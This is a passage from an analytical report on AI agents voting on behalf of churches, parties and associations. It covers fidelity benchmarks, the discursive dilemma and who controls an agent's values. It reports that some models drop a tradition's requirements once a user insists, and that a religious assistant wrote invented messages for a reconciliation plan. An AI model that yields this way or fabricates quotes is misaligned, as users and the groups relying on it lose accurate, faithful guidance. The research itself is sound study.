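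GPT-5.6 Terra, which had the one-line description of the user, began well by explaining that the Church can't approve of assisted dying, but that refusing it didn't mean leaving the father in agony. It made the father's own wishes the main concern for the days before Friday and suggested calling a priest. Gemini, one of the two judges, scored this +1.

The user then asked the model to set the faith aside and give the sensible answer. Terra agreed, went through a checklist on mental capacity and coercion, and concluded that if the father met those conditions, his choice would carry "very great weight" in secular ethics. Gemini's score fell to −1, the largest drop the scale allows.

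Whether this is a failure depends on who the model works for. If it works for the user, it arguably did as it was told. Kadous and colleagues count it as a failure because they judge advice by the tradition's own texts rather than by what the user wants at that moment. A group agent bound to the Catechism would need to meet this stricter standard, since otherwise anyone who could send it a message could talk it out of the group's position.

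### Why the guide helped under pressure

Naming the faith roughly doubled the share of correct first answers, but about one in six of these got worse after the pushback. With the guide, the three best models' answers got almost no worse. Kadous and colleagues compared pairs of conversations with the same scenario and model in which the user asked to leave religion out. In 424 pairs, the model gave in when only the faith was stated but not when it had the guide. The reverse happened in 54 pairs.

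In the transcripts, the models without the guide tended to keep their practical advice but drop the tradition's specific requirement, while with the guide they kept the requirement as part of the advice. Overall, models became least faithful when the user insisted. False claims of authority had the least harmful effect, and most models stayed as faithful or became more so when the user made one.

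The judges used the same guide to score the answers, so the guide may have raised scores partly by showing the models what the judges would reward. It also raised the scores for secular philosophy by 0.27, slightly more than the 0.24 for Sunni Islam, so some of the gain may come from general instructions on how to give firm advice.

The guide was also right next to the dilemma. In a companion experiment, the researchers put up to 12,000 tokens (roughly 9,000 words) of filler between the two, which weakened the guide's effect, most of all for Catholicism and Sunni Islam. A model trained to follow the guidance without a prompt followed it more closely at first and declined about half as fast. An agent that has to read a long budget before voting could have the same problem, so its builder should probably repeat the guide next to the final question.

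### Retrieval without a guide

*JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) ran an earlier version of the test for Sunni Islam alone. It included Ansari, a specialised Islamic assistant that looks up religious texts and runs on Gemini 3.5 Flash. When users didn't state their faith, Ansari scored +0.48 and plain Gemini −0.26. But when both had the same one-page guide, plain Gemini reached +0.70 and Ansari +0.66. This gap is within the margin of error, so the specialised system seems to have added little once both had a good guide.

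One case shows how retrieval can go wrong. A user wanted to reconcile two estranged brothers by telling each one kind things the other had never said. Ansari found a real teaching that permits a well-meant lie to make peace, told the user that the plan was praiseworthy and wrote the invented messages. The judges gave this response the lowest score. Gemini with the guide refused to invent quotes and offered truthful messages instead.

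Kadous and Olsen treat Ansari's answer as a misuse of a real text. But the teaching appears to cover this case, and some scholars might agree with Ansari. The score depends on how the builders interpret the tradition, as well as on how the model does.

Ansari also gave way to insistence about as badly as Gemini, the model it is built on, with a drop of 0.60 against 0.59. Adding one prompt instruction to hold steady raised Ansari's overall score from +0.48 to +0.84, which is encouraging for groups that can't afford to train a model.

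### How far to trust these scores

No human rated the full set of conversations. The two judges mostly agreed (their scores correlated at 0.83), but both were language models and could make the same mistakes. One judge, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was also one of the models tested. This probably mattered little, since the other judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored Gemini's advice only 0.03 lower than Gemini did.

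The scenarios are all in English, which is a serious gap because GPT-4o did much worse on Islamic law in Arabic than in English. Language models drafted the scenarios under the researchers' direction. Experts in Sunni Islam, Judaism and Catholicism have each completed an audit of ten sampled scenarios from their tradition, and all three are among the paper's authors. The Protestant questions cover only points on which the main denominations agree.

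The lower scores for Catholicism and Sunni Islam may arise because models tend to avoid telling a user that something is forbidden, or because the scoring notes for these traditions are stricter. Kadous and colleagues favour the first explanation but acknowledge that their data can't rule out the second.

### Default values in religion

When users didn't state a faith, the models tended to answer like a secular therapist. Kadous and colleagues read a sample of the failed conversations and found eight recurring assumptions, including that personal choice comes first, that guilt is a symptom to relieve, that people may renegotiate their commitments and that telling someone they are wrong does harm.

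For example, one man's weekly client meeting clashed with Friday prayers. Inkling correctly explained that the congregational prayer is a distinct obligation, then told him that only he could decide whether to put it off. In another scenario, a bereaved daughter asked for a budget that would cover weekly sessions with a medium. The Catechism rejects consulting mediums, but Qwen drew up the budget and raised her spending on the sessions from $150 to $600 a month.

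The researchers identified the eight assumptions by reading the transcripts themselves, without independent coders. Many people would consider these assumptions good practice in secular counselling, but they become a problem when a group wants something else. For example, if a church votes on whether to keep a rule binding, its agent could lean towards making the rule optional, especially if the guide doesn't address that rule directly.

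A second study, *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026), measures how often models mention religion. It tested 27 models on 150 questions about matters such as grief, marriage and honesty. Any mention of a religion, a religious leader or a practice such as prayer earned full credit. The models mentioned religion in about 8% of their answers.

The researchers also asked 1,125 US adults whether they would expect an answer to such questions to refer to religion. On average, people chose "maybe". For example, the models almost never mentioned religion when asked what to do after making a lot of mistakes in the past year, although the survey's expectation score for that question was 0.63 out of 1.

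This comparison exaggerates the gap because Wingate and colleagues kept only the 150 of their 343 questions with the largest mismatch between people and models. Also, people who expect that religion might come up don't necessarily want it in every answer. One of the 150 questions is how old the universe is, and many religious people would be satisfied with the answer 13.8 billion years.

The judge may also have been too strict. It gave no credit to the sample answer to the question about past mistakes, even though that answer suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor". The paper also contradicts itself on where models mention religion least. According to the results section, models mention religion more readily when the subject is grief, but the discussion lists grief among the lowest-scoring areas.

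Still, a rate of 8% under such a lenient criterion is good evidence that models are secular by default. That leaves open whether they can follow a religion when told to, but the FaithfulBench results suggest that they mostly can.

### Default values in politics

Researchers usually describe models' default politics as left of centre. For example, *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reports that in earlier simulations, models with no assigned persona drifted towards progressive positions. Newer evidence from Switzerland suggests that this depends on how researchers question the model.

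In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models the questionnaire from the Swiss voting-advice site smartvote. As in earlier studies, their answers tended to be closest to those of left-wing politicians. Barmettler then gave leading models the official information on 48 referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and had them vote yes or no. On these votes, most of the eight models in the main analysis agreed most with the centrist party Die Mitte. A ninth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused to vote in 98% of cases when asked in German and given a short summary.

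Two models voted against most of the 48 proposals. Grok 4.20 supported 3 and Mistral Large supported 8. They rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so this looks like a bias against change. The language of the question also affected how some models voted. Mistral's votes were consistent across Switzerland's four national languages only 50% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-5.4.

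GPT-5.4 also voted with the actual majority on 47 of the 48 referendums. That may partly reflect memory, since reports of many of the results could have been in its training data.

The study measures the models' default values, not their fidelity, because none of them had a party to follow. Its results are still a reason for a group to test several models. If the group's charter doesn't cover a proposal, an agent built on Grok might well vote no where one built on another model would vote yes. In a multilingual association, members' agents could even vote differently depending on the language of the ballot.

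Older models could be just as one-sided in the other direction. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Llama 3.1 70B supported 43 of 47 proposals without a persona. This was partly because about two-thirds of the speeches in the prompt were in favour. When the researchers replaced the speeches with ones arguing the opposite, the model's yes votes fell to 32. The overall voting behaviour of two versions of Qwen2.5 didn't change.

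### Predicting votes in the European Parliament

The main part of that study is the largest test of whether models can vote like members of particular parties. The researchers took 47 important votes from 2024, in which 710 members cast 27,770 individual votes. For each member, they gave a model personal details such as name, age, country, national party and European group, along with speeches from the debate with the names of speakers and parties removed. The model then voted for or against, or abstained.

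The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a weighted F1 score of 0.793. For each of the three options, F1 combines precision *P* (how many of the model's predictions of that option were right) with recall *R* (how many of the real votes for that option it found):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The weighted score averages the F1 scores for the three options, weighting each by how common that option was. About 77% of the real votes were in favour, so a decent score is easy to get. A rule that always predicts "for" has a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.87 for that option. It scores zero on the other two, so its weighted score is about 0.67 (the paper's exact figure is 0.666). The model's score was roughly 38% of the way from this rule's score to a perfect one.

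The model also predicted the majority position of each European group correctly in 86% of cases. Predicting a group's position is closer to what a group agent has to do, but so many votes were in favour that always guessing "for" would probably get most group positions right too.

The model's mistakes about group positions, like its mistakes about individual votes, mostly involved the edges of the political spectrum. The model almost never predicted an abstention, although about 6% of real votes were abstentions. The researchers suggest that politicians often abstain for tactical reasons, such as a conflict between their national party and their European group, and the prompt contained little about such conflicts.

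The groups at the edges were also the easiest to sway. When the researchers reversed the arguments in the speeches, simulated members of these groups voted against proposals much more often, while those in the centre hardly changed. This is the closest evidence of how a ballot's preamble might influence a group agent. It suggests that an agent is most likely to be swayed when it votes for a group whose values are furthest from the model's defaults, which are also the groups that most need an agent to keep to its position.

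In a small experiment, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.681 when given only a politician's name. Adding the politician's national party raised the score to 0.722, close to the 0.728 it reached with all the details. The model was relying heavily on what it had learned about parties in training, which wouldn't help it vote on behalf of a local association's members.

### Newer tests of party voting

Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 are old models, and current ones would probably do better. A search in early December 2026 found no repeat of the European Parliament test with current models, though one may exist.

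*PoliticalSim* (2026) is a newer simulation of elections and legislatures in which individual influences can be switched on or off. Party discipline and the interests of constituents both strongly affected how the simulated lawmakers behaved. With the small open model gpt-oss-20b, the simulation's ranking of parties by seats correlated with the real ranking at above 0.6 in four of seven countries. Ranking parties is a looser test than predicting individual votes, so this result doesn't show whether newer models have overcome the older ones' problems with abstentions and smaller groups.

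Party discipline also makes it harder to define a right answer. Gudiño-Rosero points out that recorded votes may not show what politicians think, because they can also reflect discipline and the choice of what comes up for a vote. A party might back a budget it dislikes to keep a coalition together. An agent that learned from this record could predict the party's next vote very well and still depart from the party's manifesto.

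### Which parties' texts models predict poorly

Some of the weakness at the political edges may come from the models' original training. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how well ten models predict the wording of party texts in 37 languages. The usual measure is perplexity. If a model gives a text of *L* tokens (words or parts of words) the probability *P*, then

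perplexity = *P*^(−1/*L*)

A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely ones. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

Lerner and Yvon used a related measure to rank five party families by how well the models predicted their manifestos in ten languages. Scores range from 0 for a family that came last in every language to 4 for one that always came first. The chat version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.1 for social democrats, 2.5 for conservatives, 2.1 for the parties further left, 1.7 for liberals and 0.6 for nationalists and the radical right.

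In speeches from the European Parliament, the same model had a perplexity of 20.4 for each of the two largest groups, one centre-left and one centre-right, and 20.5 for the Eurosceptic group Europe of Freedom and Democracy. It did worse on the greens (24.4), the conservative ECR group (24.9) and members without a group (25.2), so the pattern isn't simply one of left against right.

Training models to follow instructions hardly changed these differences. Across parties, the perplexity of the chat versions correlated almost perfectly with that of the original models. This suggests that a developer's usual fine-tuning probably won't fix the problem for a group, although fine-tuning on the group's own texts might help.

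Perplexity is only indirect evidence of how a model would vote. Lerner and Yvon show that models translate a party's speeches less well when perplexity is higher, but they didn't test whether models misunderstand the party's positions. Unusual wording can make a text hard to predict even when its meaning is obvious. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the findings may not apply to today's leading systems.

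### From advice and predictions to votes

The Swiss study gives the most direct reason for caution about treating answers as votes. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict the direction of its referendum votes. But the study tested only eight models, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Part of the contrast may also come from the format, since the questionnaire allowed "rather yes" and "rather no" and the referendums didn't.

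Advice tests also reward things that don't matter in a vote. An answer on FaithfulBench can earn half a point for pointing in the right direction, and its score depends partly on how well it supports the person. In a vote, the hospice either gets the nurses' money or it doesn't, and a thoughtful explanation doesn't make up for the wrong choice.

Voting may be easier in one respect, because a group agent doesn't have to chat with members before it votes, so the group could remove the kind of pushback that changed Terra's answer. The agent would still encounter arguments in the ballot itself. But a default vote counts unless the member steps in, whereas a person who gets bad advice has a chance to notice before acting on it.

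Prediction tests use real votes, but they score models on agreement with what politicians did, and a model can score well for reasons unrelated to the group's values. Suppose a model without the group's charter votes as the charter requires on 40 of 50 past ballots, because its default values happen to agree. With the charter, it gets the same 40 right and 5 more. Its score is now 90%, but the charter corrected only 5 of the 10 votes the model had got wrong without it.

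A group should run its past ballots twice, with and without the value set, and look mainly at the ballots where its values and the model's defaults differ. It should include some ballots that the charter doesn't settle, to see whether the agent asks the member. It should also use ballots from after the model's training ended, or new ones, so that the model can't have learned the results in training.

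Small groups will struggle to find enough ballots to test an agent. By the usual statistical standards, it takes roughly 240 ballots to tell an agent that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time, and many associations hold only a few votes a year. They could write practice ballots, but someone would have to decide the correct vote on each one, preferably before seeing the agent's answer.

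## Who decides what the group's values are

Whoever writes the correct answers to a set of practice ballots decides what the group's values require. Those answers could be based on the group's source text, or on the judgment of the office-holders who interpret it, the members, or the company that built the model. These four can easily lead to different votes on the same ballot.

Suppose a vegetarian society has a charter from 1920 in which members promise not to eat the flesh of animals, and its stated aim is to end the killing of animals for food. The society has to vote on whether to put its label on meat grown in a factory from the cells of a living cow. The wording of the promise counts against the label because the product is animal flesh, but the aim supports it because no animal dies. The executive opposes the label because it could confuse shoppers, while 60% of the members favour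 it. A model with no further instructions might treat the question as a matter of personal choice.

### The text

The best argument for taking a group's values from its text is that the text binds leaders as well as members. People could read it before they joined, and it stays the same when a new faction wins control of the executive. If the agent follows a charter that only a two-thirds vote can amend, a new chair can't quickly redirect thousands of votes.

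But someone has to choose between different readings of a text. Nothing in the society's charter ranks the promise above the aim. The society could add a rule for resolving conflicts, but someone would eventually have to interpret that rule too.

Even choosing the text involves interpreting the tradition. For the Jewish scenarios in FaithfulBench, which tests advice to religious users, Kadous and colleagues used *Mesillat Yesharim*, an eighteenth-century guide to ethics, instead of the better-known legal code *Shulhan Arukh*. They reasoned that no legal code gives accurate verdicts without its commentaries and later rulings, and that a code would turn every dilemma into a legal question. If one synagogue gave its agent the first book and another gave its agent the second, the agents could vote differently, and both synagogues could truthfully say they follow a respected Jewish text.

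Kadous and colleagues ran into a bigger problem with Protestantism. Protestants share a Bible of 66 books, but each denomination has its own confession, a statement of belief that binds only the churches that adopt it. The researchers first wrote 100 scenarios covering six denominational families, with one guide for all of them. Models given this guide averaged +0.79 on the Lutheran scenarios and +0.32 on the Methodist ones. The researchers concluded that they were measuring which denomination the guide resembled, and dropped the set from the scoring. The Methodist scenarios may also have been harder. Still, if a council of Protestant churches built an agent from a single guide, its votes could follow Lutheran beliefs without anyone having chosen that.

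To measure the disagreement directly, Kadous and colleagues wrote 50 ordinary pastoral questions and had a language model answer each one seven times, as a Lutheran, Reformed, Anglican, Baptist, Methodist, Pentecostal and Anabaptist. Each answer used only the texts that tradition considers authoritative. Two models compared the answers blind, and a third decided where they differed. The practical advice was the same on 39 questions (78%) and differed only in emphasis on 3 (6%). On the other 8 (16%) the traditions disagreed, mainly about the use of force, oaths, rules for the body and the calendar, and money and household matters. The final Protestant test contains 36 of the 39 questions on which the advice was the same. The researchers left out one on which every tradition was silent and two that a reviewer considered contested.

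The 78% probably overstates how often a joint Protestant agent could vote without taking sides. The same family of models wrote and compared all the answers, which may have made them more alike. Churches also rarely hold a ballot on something they all agree about, so disputed questions are probably more common on ballots than among ordinary pastoral questions.

Splitting the agent by denomination only partly helps, because churches within the same tradition can disagree. The study noted such disagreements, including one between two large American Lutheran bodies, but didn't resolve them. The Evangelical Lutheran Church in America ordains women and the Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod doesn't, so the instruction "vote as a Lutheran" doesn't settle how to vote on a female pastor. The study's Protestant guide refers disputed questions to the user's own church. A group agent could similarly return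 such ballots to the member.

### Office-holders

Most groups already have people whose job is to settle these questions, such as bishops, an executive committee or a rules committee. They can give reasons and deal with cases that nobody imagined when the text was written, and in many groups they can lose their positions if they do the job badly. If the vegetarian society's executive ruled on cell-grown meat, members could at least question it about the ruling at the next annual meeting.

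Office-holders could interpret the rules in their own favour. Suppose an executive proposes to extend its own term from three years to five, and the charter requires "regular" elections. If the executive also tells the agent what "regular" means, the executive decides how every absent member votes on the extension. A separate body should interpret the charter on such ballots, or the agent should leave them to the members.

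How much an agent's builder has to interpret a group's values depends on how the group organises its authority. The Catholic Church has a central teaching office. Bishops drafted the Catechism and the pope promulgated it, so the builder can use a statement of Catholic teaching that office-holders have already approved. The same office can also change the text, as Pope Francis did in 2018 when he revised the paragraph on the death penalty. The paragraph had allowed executions in very rare cases, and it now calls them inadmissible. An agent that uses the 1997 edition could therefore support a measure that the current text rules out.

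Popes also use encyclicals, formal letters on doctrine or ethics, to clarify and update Catholic teaching, as RSIS's *Religious Authority and the Global Conversation on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* explains. The latest, *Magnifica Humanitas*, was published on 25 May 2026. A Catholic association can therefore look to encyclicals for updates, but it still has to decide how much weight each kind of statement carries and apply the statements to its own affairs. Monsignor Paul Tighe, a Vatican official who works on AI, has stressed that communities carry an encyclical forward by receiving and interpreting it, according to Vatican City State.

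Sunni Islam has no equivalent office. Its schools of law disagree because they apply different methods to the same sources, and Elmahjub and colleagues point out that more than one of their rulings can be valid. An association with members from several schools could have its agent apply each member's own school, but the agent would no longer cast all the votes the same way. Or it could adopt one school for everyone, but the agent would then cast some members' votes under rulings they don't follow. A builder who trains the agent on the religious rulings of a single website makes this choice by accident. Elmahjub and colleagues warn that data from one source could create a "legal monoculture" that erases the differences between schools.

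### What religious authorities say about AI rulings

The religious authorities that have commented on AI mostly accept it as an aid and reject it as a source of rulings. In Islam the debate is about fatwas, which are scholars' answers to questions of religious law. In *Resolving Family Issues*, Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir ‘Ayyad, argues that being able to generate an answer is different from having the authority to issue a fatwa. A mufti is accountable for a ruling and tries to understand the person who asks, whereas a machine may respond only to the words in the prompt. ‘Ayyad also worries that a model could overlook a difference between schools of Islamic law, or mix opinions from different contexts into a conclusion that no qualified scholar would endorse.

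Ata's *Can Muslims use AI to interpret holy Quran?* reports that ‘Ayyad has also declared it impermissible to rely on AI alone to interpret the Qur'an. The secretary-general of Egypt's Supreme Council for Islamic Affairs similarly says that AI tools are neither an approved religious reference nor a standard for rulings, according to Shorouk News' *أمين الأعلى للشئون الإسلامية* (2026). Republika's *Kemenag* (2026) reports that Indonesia's religious affairs ministry acknowledges that AI preachers are popular with young people but insists that they can't replace scholars.

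None of this amounts to a ban. In Ahram Online's *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence*, Egypt's Grand Mufti calls for integrating AI into how fatwas are issued. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) permits AI by default under six conditions, including a lawful purpose, protection of rights, and transparency. The resolution doesn't cover AI rulings, but it recommends studying whether AI should have legal personality, which could matter for ‘Ayyad's point about accountability.

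Earlier state projects raised the question of who would be in charge. CSIS's *Chat GPMufti* describes how the Egyptian government's interest in AI fatwas worsened an existing dispute with religious leaders over state interference in their work. The United Arab Emirates also dropped its "Virtual Ifta'" programme within two years, but because the government had moved on to business uses of AI.

Pope Leo XIV's best-known advice to priests on AI is to resist using it to prepare homilies, because people lose abilities they don't exercise (*Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*, 2026). His argument concerns what priests should do for themselves. A similar argument could apply to members who stop thinking about how to vote, but Leo didn't make it.

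These statements don't deal with voting, and many ballots need no religious ruling. A mosque association voting on which roofer to hire could probably use an agent without consulting a mufti. But if the association votes on an interest-bearing loan, the agent has to apply Islamic law on interest. To meet ‘Ayyad's objection, the association could have a qualified scholar decide whether the loan is permissible and let the agent apply the answer. The scholar would then be accountable for the ruling, and the agent's work would be mostly clerical.

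### Party platforms

Parties rewrite their texts more often than religions do, and they differ in who has the final say. In Germany the law gives this power to the party congress, where delegates can debate and amend the programme line by line, so an agent would have clauses that delegates have examined. But congresses often choose vague wording to keep rival factions together. Because an agent has to choose a specific option in each vote, it would have to settle questions that the congress deliberately left open.

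Leaders can produce a clearer text and update it faster, but they can also choose not to update it. In 2020 the US Republican Party kept its 2016 platform instead of writing a new one. That platform attacked "the current administration", which meant Barack Obama's when it was written. By 2020 the current administration was Donald Trump's, so an agent that read the platform literally would have opposed its own party's president.

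A members' ballot gives a platform the broadest backing, but members usually have to accept or reject the whole platform. In 1996 about 95% of the British Labour members who voted approved the party's draft manifesto. A member who liked its health policy but disliked its tax policy could not vote on them separately. Such a result is good evidence that members preferred the package to nothing, but it doesn't help an agent when two of the manifesto's promises conflict.

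Any of these texts can go out of date quickly. The German Greens campaigned in 2021 against sending weapons to war zones. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and in late April a small party congress backed sending heavy weapons there. During those two months, an agent bound to the manifesto would have voted against arms for Ukraine on behalf of every Green member, while an agent that followed the leadership might have voted in favour before the congress met.

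A party could limit this problem by giving each clause a review date, after which the agent asks the member, though that wouldn't have helped here because the manifesto was only months old. The party would also need a way to suspend a clause until the congress can meet. Suspending a clause is safer than letting leaders replace it, because suspension returns the votes to the members.

When the text doesn't cover a subject, the agent could apply the party's general principles, wait for a ruling from the leadership or ask the member. Applying general principles is the riskiest option, since "freedom" or "solidarity" can support almost any vote, which leaves the choice of vote to the model. A leadership ruling is reasonable if it expires at the next congress.

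### The members and the discursive dilemma

The votes belong to the members, so they have the strongest claim to decide what values the agent follows. If they wrote the charter together, nobody could complain that the agent was imposing someone else's values on them. Some churches would reject this because they believe that doctrine comes from God and can't be decided by vote. There is also a logical problem, even for the most democratic association.

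Suppose three people run a housing co-operative and want to put its values into an agent. They vote separately on two principles, that the co-op should house more people and that it may take on debt. They then consider a measure to buy the house next door with a mortgage. All three agree that the co-op should buy it only if both principles hold.

| | House more people | Take on debt | Buy with a mortgage |
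| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amir | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beth | Yes | No | No |
| Carlos | No | Yes | No |
| Result | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Fails 1–2 |

Each member's views are consistent, but the group's majority views contradict each other. An agent given the two agreed principles concludes that the co-op should buy the house. If it votes for all three members, the measure passes 3–0, though it would have failed in an ordinary ballot. With 900 members split in the same proportions, the agent would cast 900 votes for a purchase that 600 of them oppose.

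This is the *discursive dilemma*, which the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first described in courts with several judges. According to Mongin's *Judgment Aggregation* (2018), the philosopher Philip Pettit then extended it to any group that can vote on either the reasons or the conclusion. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) retells one of Pettit's examples, in which three employees consider a pay sacrifice. A majority accepts each criterion for making the sacrifice, yet all three reject it. Longer charters make this problem worse. If a conclusion requires ten conditions and each of ten members rejects a different one, every condition passes 9–1 but nobody supports the conclusion.

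The dilemma can arise from ordinary patterns of opinion. If 60% of members accept each of two principles, and accepting one is unrelated to accepting the other, only 36% accept both (0.6 × 0.6). Under that assumption, each principle would need about 71% support before most members accepted both, and therefore the conclusion. In practice, members who accept one of their group's principles are probably more likely to accept the others, which makes the dilemma less common.

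One reply is that the agent is right to vote yes. The members approved both principles and should accept what follows from them, and a group that ignores its own principles whenever it dislikes a result is hard to hold to anything. This argument is stronger for a court, which owes people consistent reasons, than for a housing co-op, which mainly owes its members a decision they can accept.

Voting on principles also gives members a reason to misstate their views. Beth wants the co-op to house more people but opposes the mortgage. If she expects the agent to combine the two principles, it makes sense for her to vote against housing more people. That principle then fails 1–2 and the agent opposes the purchase, but the charter no longer reflects what most members believe.

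Another reply is to let members vote on each measure directly. This always follows the majority, but it leaves the agent with nothing to decide, and the group's decisions can contradict its charter. Pettit recognised that when the two conflict, the group either acts against principles it has endorsed or does something that most of its members reject.

A group could also set a higher bar for principles. If more than 75% of members accept each of two principles, fewer than 25% reject each one. Fewer than half can then reject at least one of them, so most members must accept both. For a conclusion that depends on *n* principles, each one needs the support of more than

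1 − 1/(2*n*)

of the members. That is 90% for five principles and 95% for ten. Few charters would contain much if every clause had to pass this test, so the agent would have to ask its members more often.

No voting rule avoids the problem entirely. The forum post *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* summarises a proof by Pettit and the political theorist Christian List. For connected questions like the co-op's, no method can do all of the following:

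- handle any combination of consistent views that the members might hold
- give every member equal weight
- decide each question only from the votes on that question, using the same rule for all of them
- always produce a complete and consistent set of answers

The higher bar violates completeness, because some principles are neither accepted nor rejected. Deriving the conclusion from the principles violates the third requirement, because the agent ignores what members think about the purchase itself. A single interpreter would also remove the dilemma. Mongin notes that the two methods always agree when there is only one judge, and that the dilemma casts doubt on the belief that courts with several judges are wiser. But in the co-op, one person would then make the decision, so members would no longer have equal weight.

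The most practical approach is probably for a group agent to publish its intended vote and reasons early, and for a modest number of objections to trigger a direct ballot. If the members reject the agent's conclusion, they should then change a principle or record an exception. The same dilemma arises with human delegates, since one bound to the co-op's principles would also vote for the mortgage. The agent makes it more serious because it can cast every member's vote, including Beth's and Carlos's.

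Members can also agree on something bad. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI's *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas* raises this objection to any ethical code for AI, whether a few people write it or many. It argues that disagreement about how to live can be valuable in itself, and prefers arrangements in which no set of voices drowns out the rest. Giving each group its own agent leaves room for disagreement between groups but not within them, because a single set of values replaces the members' various views.

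### The company that built the model

An AI company has the weakest claim to speak for a church or union, but there is a case for giving it some say. It can hold its model to limits that protect outsiders, such as refusing to help a group organise violence, and the group shouldn't be able to remove these limits by vote. The company also usually has no stake in the group's internal disputes, unlike the group's executive.

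The objection is that the company's influence goes well beyond such limits and that nobody in the group agreed to it. When a charter doesn't cover a ballot, the model's default values can decide the vote. Kadous and colleagues argue that the therapeutic assumptions they found in models' advice, such as putting personal choice first, form a distinct moral tradition that only appears neutral. This causes no visible problem when the user's religion agrees with that tradition, but when it doesn't, the model can replace the user's values with its own unnoticed.

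The Oxford article recounts a related concern from Pope Leo, who argues in *Magnifica Humanitas* that making AI more moral isn't enough if a few people decide what counts as moral. Many religious and civic activists seem to agree. RadicalxChange's *Can AI See Me?* (2026) describes an online deliberation in July 2026 with 39 participants, which faith and civic groups convened as a side event to a UN meeting on AI. Twenty-eight of 35 voters agreed that whoever sets an AI's values should be answerable to the people it affects. RadicalxChange's full record, *Every statement and vote*, shows that 23 of 33 also agreed that AI mostly reflects the values of wealthy, secular societies and that this is a major problem.

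The participants were less united about building their own AI. Two-thirds (24 of 36) thought a community should have the chance to make or adapt an AI that reflects its values, while 3 disagreed and 9 passed. The participants had chosen to attend the event, so the figures don't represent believers in general. The organisers had also written the statements in advance, using words like "answerable" that are hard to disagree with.

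A group can reduce the company's influence by writing fuller instructions and having the agent ask the member about anything the instructions don't cover. The group can't remove that influence completely, because the model still has to interpret the instructions.

### Who may change the encoding

Control over the charter means little if someone else controls the files that turn it into votes. At least four things can change an agent's votes, and different people usually control them:

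| What changes | Who can usually change it | What members would see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source text | Members, a congress or a teaching office | A public decision |
| Written guide and ranking of principles | Staff or a contractor | Nothing, unless the group publishes each version |
| Collection of passages the agent searches | Staff or a contractor | Nothing, unless the group publishes a list |
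| The model | The company | Perhaps a new version number |

The vegetarian society might need a two-thirds vote to amend its charter, but an employee could reverse the vote on cell-grown meat by putting the aim above the promise in the guide. It would be sensible for the society to judge each change to the guide by its effects, which it could check by running a fixed set of test ballots before and after the change. A change that reverses any of these votes should need the same approval as a charter amendment.

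Some votes may change by chance. When Kadous and colleagues had the same AI judge score the same conversations again, about 3% of its verdicts switched between positive and negative. An equally unstable agent would change one or two votes in 50 even without an amendment. The group should therefore run each test ballot several times and have someone review any vote that changes between runs.

An executive that can edit the guide after seeing a motion can tailor it to get the result it wants. The group could prevent this by freezing the guide when it announces a ballot and applying later changes only to later ballots. Freezing the model is harder, because companies withdraw old versions. A group that runs an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, can keep the same version for as long as it likes.

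FaithfulBench offers a partial example of how amendments could work. Its scenarios and guides are public, and reviewers use a web tool to approve passages, flag them or suggest new wording. The public record lists corrections as numbered versions that credit the reviewer. After a review of the Jewish material led to changes in the guide and in the scoring notes for four scenarios, the researchers rescored the answers. The average scores changed by less than they normally vary when answers are rescored without any changes. A group could copy the public record and the rescoring, but it would need to add a vote by its members, since the researchers chose the reviewers.

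Members would probably welcome such a procedure. In the RadicalxChange deliberation, 32 of 33 voters agreed that communities should be able to contest an AI's portrayal of their tradition and have mistakes corrected, and nobody disagreed. But members will struggle to challenge the agent if they can't see how it works, so the group should publish its written guide, the ranking, the list of sources and the history of changes. In the same deliberation, 22 of 25 voters wanted AI to disclose when a response comes from a particular worldview.

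A group sometimes has good reasons for secrecy. If a union's guide includes the lowest pay rise the union would accept, publishing the guide reveals that figure to the employer. Opponents could also study a public guide and word a motion so that the agent supports it. The union could keep such details in a separate file, let auditors elected by the members read it, and publish it once the negotiations are over.

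Members also can't tell from the guide alone how the model will apply it. A member of the vegetarian society could know both sentences of the charter by heart and still be unable to predict the agent's vote on cell-grown meat. So members should be able to test the agent on ballots of their own, using the same version that will cast the real votes.

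## Whether the agent represents the members

Members may test their agent and find that it follows the charter on every ballot, even though most of them might have voted differently. Whether the agent then fails to represent them depends on what representation means, a question political theorists have debated since before voting agents existed.

### Pitkin's senses of representation

Most discussions start from *The Concept of Representation* (1967) by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. Pitkin describes representing people as making them present again where they are absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the different senses Pitkin found in this idea. Four matter most here: authorisation (how the representative got the position), accountability (whether the represented can demand reasons and impose penalties), likeness (whether the representative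 resembles them) and acting for them (whether the representative advances their interests).

In the earlier example of the teachers' union, suppose the agent follows the executive and accepts the two-tier pay deal, which the newly qualified teacher wants to reject.

The agent could do well on authorisation. If the new teacher signed a form letting it vote, it has their explicit permission. If the union's conference adopted the agent by majority vote, the permission is weaker, particularly for a member who opposed the decision. Either way, authorisation doesn't indicate how well a representative does the job.

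The political scientist Jane Mansbridge separates two parts of accountability, giving reasons and facing penalties. An agent can give reasons for every vote in seconds, but they may not be what produced the vote. Penalties don't work on software, which has no career to lose, so the teacher can only punish the people behind it by voting out the executive. Mansbridge also argues that penalties matter less when people choose a representative who already shares their aims. This is probably the best defence of a group agent's accountability, since members can read its guide before they trust it. But the majority or the executive chose this agent, and the new teacher may not share their aims.

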